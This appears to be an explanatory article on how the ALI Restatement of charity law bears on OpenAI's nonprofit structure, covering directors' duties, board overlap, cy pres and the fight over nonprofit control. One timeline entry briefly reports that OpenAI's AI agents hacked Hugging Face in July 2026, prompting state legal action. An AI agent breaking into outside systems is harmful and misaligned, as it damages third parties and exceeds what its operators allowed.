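# How the ALI Restatement of Charitable Nonprofit Organizations applies to OpenAI

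## The Restatement, Jill Horwitz and OpenAI's nonprofit structure

The *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* is a 670-page treatise on United States charity law. The American Law Institute (ALI), an independent organization of judges, practising lawyers and law professors, published it in 2021. Jill Horwitz, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), led the drafting as its Reporter. It covers the founding of charities, the duties of the people who run them, changes to a charity's purpose, gifts with conditions, supervision by state attorneys general, and lawsuits by private parties.

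OpenAI's founders set it up as a charitable nonprofit in 2015, and its board added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for the nonprofit to give up control of that business, but in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it decided that the nonprofit would keep control. Whether the nonprofit could legally have given up control is a question of charity law, and the Restatement covers the main doctrines that the answer depends on.

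### What a Restatement is

Much of American private law is common law, which judges build up case by case and which differs from state to state. A Restatement gathers those rules for one field. According to the American Law Institute, reporters examine court decisions, statutes and regulations and draft from them an authoritative statement of the law "at its best". That standard leaves room for choice, so where states disagree, the reporters pick one rule, note the conflict and give their reasons. A Restatement mostly describes existing law, but it also makes some recommendations on contested points.

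Legislatures do not enact Restatements. Lawyers and judges treat them as persuasive but not binding authority, as the Nonprofit Law Blog notes in *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*. A judge must follow any state statute or higher court precedent that settles a point. If there is none, the judge may adopt the Restatement's rule because it is based on a survey of many states' decisions and years of review by other lawyers. The rule then becomes law in that state, on the authority of the court that adopted it.

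The Restatement of Charitable Nonprofit Organizations says in its introduction that common law is still the primary source on the definition of a charity, governance, changes of purpose, restrictions on assets, and standing (the right to bring a particular claim in court). It adds that even where statutes dominate, the older common-law rules affect how courts interpret those statutes.

OpenAI is subject to Delaware and California law, as well as federal tax law. Delaware law applies because the founders incorporated the nonprofit there. California's attorney general also oversees it because it operates in the state and has registered there as a charity, as Chan Loui (2024) explained in *OpenAI's structure raises questions about protecting its charitable mission*. States differ on whether a charity that changes its purpose must keep using its existing assets for the old one or may use them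 for any charitable purpose, and the answer also depends on the restrictions attached to the assets, according to Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*. A Restatement rule is evidence, sometimes good evidence, of how a Delaware or California court might decide, but a legal argument would start from that state's own statutes and cases.

### How the ALI made this one, and why

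The ALI's Council approved the project in 2000 as a set of Principles. According to the ALI Adviser, a website about the Institute's projects, Principles are mainly for legislatures, agencies and private organizations, while a Restatement guides courts in a field that already has an established body of law. The law professor Evelyn Brody drafted chapters on governance, gifts and enforcement, which are listed in *Principles of the Law of Nonprofit Organizations, various drafts* (Brody, 2013). During the drafting it became clear that the text mainly reflected existing law, and in 2014 the Council changed the project to a Restatement. A participant in a 2015 advisers' meeting expected the drafters to convert and adapt the earlier work (UC Davis School of Law, 2015).

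Horwitz at first shared the post of Reporter with Marion Fremont-Smith of Harvard, who had worked on the earlier attempts. According to the American Law Institute's page for the *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, Fremont-Smith served from 2013 to 2017 and then became a consultant to the project, and Nancy McLaughlin of the University of Utah became Associate Reporter in 2017. ALI members approved most of the sections on governance and changes of purpose in 2016, those on attorneys general and private lawsuits in 2017, and the final draft on 20 May 2019. From that vote on, the approved drafts could be cited as the ALI's official position, according to its announcement, *Restatement of Charitable Nonprofit Organizations Is Approved* (2019). OpenAI had announced its for-profit subsidiary only ten weeks earlier, so most of the relevant rules were in place before OpenAI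 had that structure.

The publication date to use for the Restatement is 2021, which appears on the Institute's own publication page, in the citation in the Jenkins Law Library's guide, *Restatement of Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, and in Horwitz's *Preface to the UCLA Symposium on the Restatement of the Law*. The ALI Adviser's page *Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* gives 2020.

Horwitz wrote in that preface that a restatement was "badly needed". The common law of nonprofits goes back to the 17th century or earlier, but few of the lawyers and judges who work with it are experts in it. Part of the difficulty is that charity law descends from the law of wills, trusts, partnerships and business corporations, and also involves property, tax and constitutional law. The ALI's Restatements of Trusts had sections on charities, but no Restatement covered the whole subject. Richard Revesz,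 then the ALI's director, gave as another reason that volunteer boards often know much less about their responsibilities than the paid directors of companies do.

The Restatement addresses the confusion in the law mainly by setting out, as far as possible, one set of rules for all charities, whether they are corporations, unincorporated associations, charitable trusts or something else. A charitable trust is an arrangement that binds property to a charitable purpose. The distinction between a corporation and a charitable trust matters to OpenAI because its nonprofit is a corporation, but its co-founder Elon Musk argued in court that his gifts had created a charitable trust.

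The book's influence is harder to judge. Roberta Ramo, a former ALI president, told the Institute that attorneys general and judges look to it, and the general counsel of the hospital group Cedars-Sinai half-jokingly suggested that advising a charity without it might be malpractice. Both spoke as guests at a symposium celebrating the book. Citations in court decisions, which the ALI collects in an annual supplement, would be a more reliable measure of its influence.

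### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2024

OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit at the top of the structure, was founded in December 2015. Its backers, including Sam Altman and Musk, announced $1 billion in funding commitments. But OpenAI (2024) reported in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it received only $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. Its researchers had also come to believe that the best systems would need ever more computing power. By 2019, OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

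Donors were not going to supply the money OpenAI needed. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that it described as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds. The first round raised more than $100 million, and Microsoft then invested $1 billion the same year.

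The nonprofit's board directed the whole group, however much capital outsiders had supplied. It did so through OpenAI GP LLC, a small company that the nonprofit wholly owned. OpenAI GP LLC ran OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, as its general partner. It also managed an operating subsidiary further down, in which Microsoft held a minority interest. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz call this subsidiary OpenAI LLC; later accounts, such as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, use the name OpenAI Global, LLC.

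OpenAI wrote several further protections into the arrangement:

- Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's charter, its statement of mission, came before their financial stake, even if they lost all of it.
- Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Payouts to investors were one such decision.
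- The board would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's commercial rights covered only technology from before that point.

The subsidiary's operating agreement also included an unusual warning that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. Horwitz pointed to this clause again in a comment to TIME in October 2025. The clause matters legally because investors would find it hard to claim that they had not been told the mission came first.

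Chan Loui doubted that these features would work. Returns of 100 times an investment are so rare that the cap might never take effect; shares of the chipmaker Nvidia had risen about 30-fold in five years. This objection is strongest for the first investors, since later ones may have had lower caps. OpenAI counted directors as independent if they held no equity in it, even if they had other ties, such as a stake in a company that does business with OpenAI. That concern applies to every vote the board took. Because Microsoft's rights stopped at AGI, there was also a financial reason to delay announcing it.

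The structure's first public test came in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Employees and investors protested, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal left. The for-profit business was reportedly valued at $80 billion to $90 billion at the time, while the nonprofit's filing for 2022 showed assets of $19 million. That figure excluded the charity's control of the business and its claim on profits above the caps, which together made up nearly all the value it held.

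### From the December 2024 plan to the present

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit.

- 27 December 2024: OpenAI announces a plan for a PBC that would run and control the business, with the nonprofit holding shares in it.
- 5 May 2025: OpenAI (2025) reverses course and says that the nonprofit will control the PBC.
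- 28 October 2025: OpenAI completes the change, known as the recapitalization, after Delaware's attorney general issues a statement of no objection and California's agrees not to oppose it in court, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- May and June 2026: a federal court dismisses Musk's lawsuit as brought too late, according to Northwestern University (2026), and OpenAI files confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*.
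- November 2026: after OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July, Delaware serves a subpoena, as Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, and California sues; OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

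Since the recapitalization, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it appoints every director of the PBC and can replace them at any time, and at closing it held 26% of the shares plus a warrant for more shares if the price rises far enough. The foundation entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with a stake worth about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the country by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

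California's new suit is based on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, which are outside charity law. The attorney general nevertheless named both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

### Horwitz's work on OpenAI

Horwitz taught at the University of Michigan before moving to UCLA in 2012. There she held the David Sanders chair in law and medicine from 2020 to 2025 and was founding faculty director of what is now the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits. After a visiting post at Northwestern in 2025, she took a permanent chair there. Northwestern Pritzker School of Law's page *Jill Horwitz* lists her as Trobman Innovation Professor of Law. Much of her research is on health care, where nonprofit and for-profit organizations have long competed.

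Horwitz first published on OpenAI on 8 January 2024, seven weeks after Altman's dismissal, when *Tax Notes Federal* carried "Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries: The Saga of OpenAI". She wrote it with two colleagues from the UCLA center, the tax scholar Ellen Aprill and the center's executive director, Rose Chan Loui. They argued that press coverage had focused on Altman when the charity and its purposes mattered more. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* is their short version of the article. In November 2024 Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui (2024) wrote for a general audience about the legal obstacles to a conversion, and in February 2025 Chan Loui and Horwitz criticized the December plan in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*. The Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits also records her comments to newspapers on Musk's $97.4 billion bid for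 OpenAI, the May 2025 reversal, the agreement with California's attorney general and the 2026 trial.

These writings have Horwitz's authority as a scholar but not the ALI's, because the ALI's members voted on the text of the Restatement and not on anything she wrote about OpenAI. She and her co-authors often make their case without relying on the Restatement. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* never mentions it and relies instead on the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, Delaware case law and federal tax law.

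## What the nonprofit's directors owe, and to whom

Directors of a charity are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to put the charity ahead of themselves. Under the Restatement, they owe a duty of loyalty (§ 2.02) and a duty of care (§ 2.03). The duty of loyalty requires a director to act in good faith and to have reason to think that the action serves "the best interests of the charity in light of its purposes" (quoted in Aprill and Horwitz 2025, *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits*). Officers and other people with similar powers owe the same duties (§ 2.01(b)). A charity may modify these duties in its founding documents but may not nullify them.

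The reference to purposes separates a charity from a business. Directors of a business corporation owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2024) in a case about Meta. A charity has no stockholders, and usually no identifiable beneficiaries who could enforce a duty. Its directors therefore owe their duties to its purposes, according to a comment on § 2.02 that appears in the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law: Duty of Loyalty*. Loyal directors can sometimes serve those purposes better by dissolving the charity and giving its assets to a similar one. Their belief that they are serving the purposes must be objectively reasonable as well as sincere.

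OpenAI's certificate of incorporation commits the nonprofit to the research, development and distribution of AI technology that will benefit the public. A director who votes for a financing deal to spare investors a loss is therefore serving the wrong interest, but the same vote is loyal if the director reasonably believes the money will advance the public benefit.

The duty of care is mainly a duty to oversee the charity. According to a comment on § 2.03, it may require more work in a complex charity than in a simple one. Aprill and Horwitz add that one way a charity can be complex is by having directors with a second allegiance.

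Directors breach the duty of loyalty mainly by taking a personal benefit at the charity's expense or by serving two organizations and favouring the wrong one. The usual legal response is disclosure followed by approval from directors who have no conflict. Aprill and Horwitz group the Restatement with two model statutes that cover officers as well as directors and let a conflicted person vote after disclosure. California's narrower § 5234 covers only people who sit on both boards, and the deal must either win enough votes without theirs or be "just and reasonable" to the charity.

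### The Delaware rule

Because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, a court would look first to Delaware cases, especially the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). The F.M. Kirby Foundation owned 15% of Alleghany, a holding company, and federal tax law gave it until 1986 to sell most of that stake. In 1985 the foundation's four directors agreed to swap the shares for American Express stock that Alleghany held. All four personally owned Alleghany shares, and two sat on Alleghany's board. Delaware's attorney general challenged the swap and asked the court to apply trust law, which nearly forbids such deals.

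The court applied the more flexible law of corporations instead, but added that those who control a charity have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Judges may not second-guess the ordinary decisions of a charity's directors any more than those of a company's. When directors have an interest in a deal, either independent directors must approve it or the interested ones must prove in court that both the bargaining and the price were fair.

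The court upheld the Kirby swap because the foundation's lawyer had bargained hard for weeks and obtained a market price, which was better than any other buyer was likely to pay. The directors did not have to canvass other buyers or pay for a bank's opinion. But the court said the foundation would have had to look elsewhere if Alleghany had offered less than the likely alternatives.

### A charity that controls a business

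Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz applied the duty of loyalty to OpenAI's structure in their *Tax Notes* article, "Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries". In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, they summarized their argument that because the nonprofit's board controlled every company in the group, the directors' duty to the charitable purposes fixed in the certificate of incorporation extended to how they used that control. The operating agreement supported this view, stating, according to Lawfare, that the company "exists to advance OpenAI, Inc.'s mission".

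Investors still matter, because a board that needs billions of dollars has to offer terms they will accept, and doing so can serve the mission. Under the article's reasoning, though, the board may treat investors' returns only as a means to the mission, not as a goal equal to it. The three scholars thought the structure was less of a danger than the people running it. If the directors neglected their duties, they thought, even a careful design would be worthless, and regulators with depleted budgets might not step in.

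In October 2024, when OpenAI was considering a restructuring, Horwitz told the Associated Press that when a charity and a for-profit company run a venture together and their interests clash, the charitable purpose must always win. *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (Beaty, 2024) quotes her as saying that enforcing this is the job of "the board first, and then the regulators and the court". The Internal Revenue Service has applied a similar rule to hospitals since 1998. A charity that puts its whole hospital into a joint venture with a for-profit partner must keep majority control and resolve conflicts between profit and its charitable purpose in favour of the charitable purpose.

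Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, replied in the same report that the board was focused on its fiduciary obligation. He said any restructuring would give the nonprofit full value for its stake and an "enhanced ability to pursue its mission". Full value would meet the duty to protect the charity's assets, but the duty of loyalty also required the directors to decide whether the nonprofit could pursue its purposes better with money than with control.

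### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The November 2023 crisis shows how the two kinds of duty can differ. At an ordinary company, directors who dismissed a successful chief executive and put the company's value at risk would have to explain how this helped shareholders. OpenAI's directors had to ask whether Altman was running the group for the nonprofit's purposes. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz thought the directors worried that they could no longer supervise Altman well enough to tell. If so, the scholars concluded, the directors were acting responsibly. They also noted that most of the directors had no financial interest in the for-profit companies.

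Almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. The three scholars gave the letter less weight because many signatories stood to gain from the company's valuation. That is a fair reason to doubt the letter as evidence of what the mission required. But the board had to consider the threat whatever the motive, since a laboratory without researchers could do little to advance the nonprofit's purposes.

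During the crisis, a remark circulated that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) treated this as an open legal question. Under the Restatement, the remark is right in principle, because a charity's best interests may not lie in its own survival, let alone a subsidiary's. In practice, directors who took this view would need reasonable grounds for it, and in Delaware they would have to reconcile it with the duty to protect the charity's assets.

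A court would probably not have overturned either Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023 or his return. Delaware judges have deferred to charity boards in personnel disputes before. In *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery*, a 2014 case that the law firm Potter Anderson summarizes, the Court of Chancery upheld a charity's removal of one of its directors and rejected the claim that the others had breached their duties. It is harder to say whether OpenAI's directors met their duty of care. If they expected a revolt by staff and investors, they needed a plan for it, and the board reversed itself within days.

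### Musk's bid

In February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. As Horwitz told Fortune (2025), only another nonprofit could own OpenAI, Inc., although OpenAI, Inc.'s board could sell its assets, as many nonprofit hospitals have done. Altman had publicly said that OpenAI was not for sale, but he had no authority to decide the matter. Horwitz said that the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board, and that the attorneys general and the courts would also be involved in a transaction of this size.

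When directors of a business corporation decide to sell control, Delaware law generally requires them to seek the best price for shareholders. A charity's directors must first ask whether a sale would advance its purposes, however high the bid. OpenAI's directors could reasonably conclude that control of a leading AI developer was worth more to the mission than any sum they could give away in grants. They could also consider what the buyer would do with the technology. The board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025, *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*).

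The bid still caused trouble because the board was considering a plan to give up control to OpenAI's own for-profit arm. Aprill told the New York Times that a charity that sells must get fair market value (*Elon Musk Leads $97.4 Billion Bid to Control OpenAI*, 2025, reposted in a newsletter). If the nonprofit accepted less from the for-profit, Aprill said, it might have to explain to regulators why it had turned down more from Musk. *Oberly* supports this view because the court judged the price against the alternatives. But the Kirby Foundation had to sell to someone, and OpenAI's nonprofit didn't have to sell at all.

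Musk offered to withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped its conversion (Botros, 2025, *Elon Musk says he'll withdraw his $97 billion bid for control*). In May the board dropped the plan to give up control, so it never had to defend a price lower than the bid. The nonprofit kept control and, in the October recapitalization, took a stake worth about $130 billion by OpenAI's valuation, which was more than the bid.

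### How independent the board is

How closely a court or regulator examines the board's decisions depends largely on whether the directors have conflicts of interest. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer at Venable, told the Associated Press that regulators care most about the process behind a decision, and often defer to a board if none of its members stands to gain. The rule in *Oberly* is similar. But *Courts, Constituencies, and the Enforcement of Fiduciary Duties in the Nonprofit Sector* (Mead and Pollack, 2016) notes that scholars and courts have long debated how much deference nonprofit directors deserve.

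OpenAI used to count a director as independent if they held no equity in OpenAI, which was a narrow test. As of June 2026, OpenAI described all eight of the Foundation's directors except Altman as independent on its structure page. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined the board in July.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, counted six of these ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

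| Director | Tie, according to Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
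| David Vélez | Head of the bank Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Head of the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |

None of these ties amounts to a breach. A conflict exists only in relation to a particular decision. The head of a company that buys OpenAI's models gains from lower prices, while OpenAI's shareholders want higher ones, but both gain if new models come out quickly. The customer ties would therefore matter most in a vote on whether to delay a release. Under the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general, a majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence.

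The overlap between the two boards is a more serious problem because it affects every dealing between the Foundation and the PBC. OpenAI's page confirms that all of the Foundation's directors at the time of the recapitalization also joined the PBC's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Vélez and Vince joined both boards, bringing the overlap to nine of ten directors. The Foundation's strongest power is its ability to replace the PBC's directors, but most of the people voting on this would be voting on their own seats. The two organizations' interests can also conflict. For example, the PBC has to supply the Foundation with staff and resources free of charge, so each request from the Foundation adds to the PBC's costs.

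OpenAI says the overlap keeps mission and commercial success together and avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who know the business from inside can supervise it better, and the two organizations have the same stated mission. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the safety committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, and that nobody had objected.

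However, a shared mission does not remove the conflict, because PBC directors must also weigh shareholders' interests on most matters, though not on safety and security. Other large foundations control companies with less overlap between the boards. Eldar and Orberg list Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex among the businesses under nonprofit control, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the Novo Nordisk Foundation has a fully independent board.

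The attorneys general obtained two partial remedies. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training in their separate duties, provided by the PBC's compliance chief and outside counsel. The Foundation also had to have, by late October 2026, a second director who, like Kolter, did not sit on the PBC's board. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The Foundation announced that he also joined the safety committee and, like Kolter, attends the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano advises the US government's center for AI standards as well, where the Foundation says he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI.

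With Christiano added to the ten, two of eleven directors serve the Foundation alone. Two votes are too few for the full board to approve a deal between the Foundation and the PBC without the dual directors' votes, so under a test like California's the deal would have to be just and reasonable. Under *Oberly*, Delaware also allows a committee of independent directors to approve such a deal. Kolter and Christiano could form one if neither has a conflict of his own. Without such approval, the dual directors might have to prove that the deal was fair. The *Oberly* court saw a seat on the other company's board as a possible motive for favouring that company, although the directors in that case also owned its stock.

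Such a committee would also need the means to do its work, and providing them is part of the directors' duty of care. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. Taylor testified in Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This accurately describes who does the research, but the Foundation's directors still have to oversee that work. Under the Restatement's comment on complex charities, part-time directors who control a company of this size would be expected to do more than most directors.

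## Whether the nonprofit could change its purpose or give up control

A charity's directors must serve its purposes, so a board that wants to do something very different may try to change those purposes. OpenAI's December 2024 plan raised this possibility because the nonprofit would have stopped directing an AI developer and concentrated on charitable projects in health care, education and science. Whether the board could make that change depended on how strictly the law restricts a charity's assets to its stated purpose.

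### The Restatement's rules on purposes and assets

According to a comment on § 4.01 of the Restatement, every asset a charity owns is restricted in at least one way. A charity must use even its "unrestricted" assets for its overall purposes. *Use of Restricted Assets During a Crisis* (Horwitz, 2023) puts it this way: "charitable purposes—not charities—own the assets". Some assets also carry a specific restriction, which comes from the terms of a gift or from what the charity told donors when it asked for money. If a donor gives a hospital $1 million for cancer research, the hospital may not spend it on a new emergency room. If the donor attaches no conditions, the hospital may build the emergency room but may not open an art museum.

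A charity can change its activities much more easily than its purposes. Horwitz notes that the meaning of a purpose can also shift, because different generations understand words such as "education" and "health" differently.

In some states a donor can agree to lift a specific restriction. Otherwise, with a few exceptions, § 4.03 requires a court case in which the state attorney general takes part. The court can then apply one of two doctrines:

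- **Cy pres (§ 3.02)** changes the purpose itself. The court must find that the existing purpose is unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. It then directs the assets to purposes that "reasonably approximate" the old ones.
- **Deviation (§ 3.03)** changes an administrative term, such as a rule about how to invest a fund, and leaves the purpose alone. The same four grounds apply, but a court may also act if the term impairs prudent management or if circumstances arise that the donor did not anticipate.

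Cy pres also applies to changes in a charity's overall purposes, though some states do not require it for assets without donor conditions. Those states follow business law more closely. The board can amend the charity's purposes and then spend everything except restricted gifts on the new ones. A 2003 draft of the ALI's project took that view. Chan Loui, writing alone in 2025, described a stricter rule that requires a court to authorize the change for any assets already devoted to the old purpose. The § 4.01 comment fits the stricter rule better because it treats even general assets as committed to the charity's purposes.

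Horwitz's 2023 article was about charities that wanted to spend their endowments during the COVID-19 pandemic, but one of its arguments applies to any board that says circumstances have changed. Horwitz wrote that managers tend to overrate the emergency in front of them, and that they want to save their own organization even when another one could pursue the same purposes better. A check by a court guards against both tendencies.

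### OpenAI's two purpose clauses

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation has had two main statements of purpose. Under the 2015 version, the nonprofit was to fund AI research, development and distribution for the public's benefit, and would seek to open-source the technology "when applicable".

The certificate filed in April 2020 instead gives the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". It lists conducting or funding AI research as one way to do this, and also lets the nonprofit support research on safety policy and efforts to distribute the technology's benefits. It replaced the promise to open-source technology with a promise to distribute it. OpenAI has said that it "rephrased" its mission in 2019 and that the new wording served the same goal.

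Under the stricter rule, the 2015 clause would still govern donations received while it was in force and anything the nonprofit got in exchange for them. The AGI clause would govern other assets acquired after the amendment. The 2015 clause could therefore cover part of the nonprofit's stake in the business. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the nonprofit transferred assets to the capped-profit company in 2019 and received a capped equity stake of equal value, based on an independent valuation. Under the more permissive rule, the AGI clause would govern everything except gifts with specific restrictions. Whether Musk's gifts had such restrictions was a separate dispute.

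The choice of clause affects the argument about control. A foundation that only paid for AI research would fit well with the 2015 wording, which is about funding. The AGI clause better supports the view that the nonprofit must keep control, because it is hard to "ensure" an outcome without power over it. But neither clause mentions control of a company, and neither would cover a general health charity.

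### The case against the December 2024 plan

In February 2025 Chan Loui and Horwitz argued that OpenAI probably could not satisfy the law on changing a charity's purpose. They did not name the Restatement, but they used the same four grounds as § 3.02. They wrote that ensuring that AGI benefits humanity was plainly neither unlawful nor impossible, and was unlikely to be wasteful. A purpose is wasteful when a charity has more money than it needs, and OpenAI was saying that it had too little.

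The remaining ground was impracticability, which Chan Loui and Horwitz called ill-defined and rarely applied. OpenAI argued that investors disliked the nonprofit's constraints. Chan Loui and Horwitz thought a court would probably reject this argument because the nonprofit's purpose was to protect humanity, not to reach AGI first.

OpenAI could argue that it needed to restructure to raise the money its purpose required. It later told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. Chan Loui reported that OpenAI might have to return $20 billion of a $40 billion round if it did not restructure by the end of 2025. Meta and Google were planning to spend up to $65 billion and $75 billion, respectively, that year. A charity that believes it must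 build the most advanced systems to influence them could reasonably see the loss of this funding as a threat to its purpose.

Even so, the investors' demands were a reason to offer ordinary shares, but not necessarily to end the nonprofit's control. In the October 2025 deal, OpenAI issued ordinary shares while the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors. In February nobody could be sure that investors would accept that, but in hindsight it is hard to argue that nonprofit control had made the purpose impracticable.

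Even with a good reason for a change, OpenAI would have needed a new purpose close to the old one. Chan Loui and Horwitz doubted that health care, education and science were close enough, because they have little to do with making sure AGI benefits everyone. They applied the traditional test, under which the new purpose must be "as near as possible" to the old one. The Restatement's "reasonably approximate" standard is looser, but general grants for hospitals or schools would probably fail it too. Grants to study AI safety, or to bring AI tools to people who could not afford them, would have a much better chance.

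### Three conditions for giving up control

Chan Loui and Horwitz did not say that the nonprofit had to remain the parent company forever. They thought it could pursue approximately the same purposes from outside if it met three conditions:

1. It should receive fair market value for its assets, including compensation for losing control and a share of the enormous value OpenAI expected to create. It should also have enough cash or other liquid resources to operate.
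2. More than half of its directors should have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners, so that the new company could not direct the charity.
3. Its work should include monitoring, evaluating and reporting on AI companies, including OpenAI.

The third condition does the most to preserve the nonprofit's purpose. A rich, independent foundation that made grants only for medical research would meet the first two conditions and still have abandoned its mission. But an outside monitor cannot stop a model's release or replace a company's directors. Whether monitoring reasonably approximates the original purpose therefore depends on how much of that purpose was to have direct power over AI development.

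### The argument that only activities would change

OpenAI could avoid cy pres if the December plan changed the nonprofit's activities but not its purpose. Chan Loui thought this "appears to be" the company's position. On this view, the nonprofit would use its share of the profits to benefit humanity in other ways. Chan Loui found the argument plausible for a charity with a general purpose but not for OpenAI, whose nonprofit mainly existed to oversee the development of AGI.

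The certificate's wording helps OpenAI somewhat, because it allows the nonprofit to fund research as well as conduct it, and to support the distribution of AI's benefits. A grant that gave rural clinics an AI diagnostic tool would fit this purpose. Under the Restatement, the nonprofit could do much more of this work without anyone's permission.

The argument is weaker for the plan as a whole. A minority shareholder that funds good projects may help some people benefit from AGI, but it has little power to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. The plan would also have removed the board's ability to put the mission ahead of profit in the company's decisions. A court could call that a change of activities only if it read "ensure" to mean roughly "support". Even then, the directors would have had to show that giving up control served the mission.

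### The argument that no price could replace control

Not For Private Gain (2025), an April open letter criticizing the plan, went further than Chan Loui and Horwitz. It argued that no amount of money could put the nonprofit in as good a position to pursue its purpose as control of a leading AI company would. The signatories included the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and ten former OpenAI employees, but not Horwitz.

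The signatories compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. They also pointed out that OpenAI had put no dollar value on control. The nonprofit would exchange its existing economic interest for shares, so it already had the wealth it was being promised.

Founders' statements supported the letter's reading of the purpose. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2019, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project with similar values that comes close to AGI first. These statements might have limited weight in court, however, because according to the letter's notes, Delaware judges apply the plain meaning of a certificate and look at outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous.

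The Manhattan Project comparison fits less well now that several companies are close to the frontier. Controlling one of them doesn't give a nonprofit control of the technology, and a foundation with well over $100 billion could support regulation, safety research and independent testing across the industry. But a foundation that pays someone to find a danger in a model can't keep the model from being released, as a controlling board can. The claim that no price is high enough is therefore hard to prove, but the power to stop a release is a good reason to require strong evidence before a board sells control.

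### OpenAI's legal reply

OpenAI set out its legal position in a 15 May 2025 letter to California's attorney general. The letter responded to a petition from a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, not to Chan Loui and Horwitz. They had criticized OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control, but OpenAI had dropped that plan by then, and the letter defended the revised one.

OpenAI argued that the recapitalization was neither a conversion nor a sale, because the nonprofit would control the new company and both would have the same mission. It said the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its capped stake in the business and its right to profits above the investors' caps, and that nobody had diverted those interests to private use. The petition cited California cases in which charities had allegedly handed assets to their own members, but OpenAI said its situation was nothing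 like theirs.

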